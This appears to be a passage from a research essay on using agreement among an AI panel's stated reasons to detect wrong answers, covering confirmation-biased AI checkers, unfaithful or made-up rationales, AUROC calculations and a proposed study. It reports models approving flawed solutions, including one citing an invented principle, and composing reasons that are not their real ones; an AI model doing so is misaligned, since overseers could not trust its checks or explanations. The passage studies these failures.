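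Sun and colleagues attribute much of the failure to a bias towards confirming the answer. The models often solved the problem themselves, got the same answer, and then overlooked the flaw in the reasoning or produced a justification for it. In four open models, the researchers replaced the internal activity produced by a valid final answer with activity from an invalid one, which changed many of the verdicts on the reasoning. A model that checks a panel's reasons may therefore approve them because the panel's answer matches its own. Hiding the answer might help, but the checking model could still work it out.

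People judged 74.5% of the flawed solutions correctly and solved 80.8% of the problems. They saw only the easier, school-level problems, on which the models also did better, so the comparison somewhat overstates how well people did relative to the models. Some of the flaws are also debatable. In one problem, Jeff has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution cites an invented "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" and asserts that there are 20 trucks, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. Sun and colleagues count this as an error, but the solution also includes the check that 20 and its double make 60, which is enough to confirm the answer.

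Asking a model to check its own output isn't a safe alternative. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) had ten models produce something with a stated property, such as a right answer with an incomplete explanation, and then judge whether their output had it. The models that agreed with themselves more often also repeated more of a set of doctor-confirmed mistakes, even after adjusting for scores on medical exam questions. With only ten models, this could reflect other differences between them, and the study found no such relation within a single model. But the result doesn't support the idea that a model's reasons are more reliable when the model approves them.

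### Whether unfaithful reasons can still reveal errors

Agreement on stated reasons can predict errors even if those reasons aren't the model's real ones, as long as reasons match at different rates for right and wrong answers. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang and colleagues even assume that a model makes up its reasons for wrong answers and that these reasons vary.

Under this assumption, unfaithful reasons would make errors easier to detect in the opening example. If the composed reasons for wrong answers match only 20% of the time instead of 80%, reasons match for 35% of wrong answers overall. The error rate is then 6.3% where reasons match and 33.5% where they differ, and the AUROC rises from 0.65 to 0.725.

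But models compose reasons for right answers too, as they may have done for atropine. Suppose that half of the reasons in both groups are composed and that these match at the same rate c, whatever it is. Then

m_R = 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × c and m_W = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × c.

The difference is 0.15 for any value of c, and the AUROC is again 0.575. Composed reasons therefore help only if they match more often for right answers than for wrong ones. Otherwise they dilute any information the faithful reasons contain. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* found no consistent relation between faithfulness and correctness, so assuming composed reasons in both groups seems more realistic than assuming them only among wrong answers.

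Wang and colleagues' AUROC of 0.587 on MedQA does not show which account is right. A weak signal could come from faithful reasons that composed ones have diluted, or from composed reasons that vary more for wrong answers. Their study did not test whether the rationales were faithful. (Their counter-evidence test doesn't depend on faithful reasons, because it records only whether the answer changes.)

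No published study appears to measure faithfulness, agreement on reasons and correctness together. Revalor and colleagues come close by linking coherence to faithfulness, but they did not relate either to correctness. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* includes correctness and the spread of answers but does not compare reasons across samples.

A study could supply the missing evidence by collecting unanimous answers to questions with known answers, including at least a hundred unanimous answers that are wrong. The researchers would record whether each panel's reasons match, then change the factor cited as decisive in the rationales and check whether the answers change as the rationales imply. They could then calculate m_R and m_W separately for panels that pass this test and panels that fail it. If the difference between m_R and m_W is much larger among panels that pass, it would be worth testing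 faithfulness before comparing reasons. If the difference is about the same in both groups, comparing reasons would be enough without the faithfulness test.
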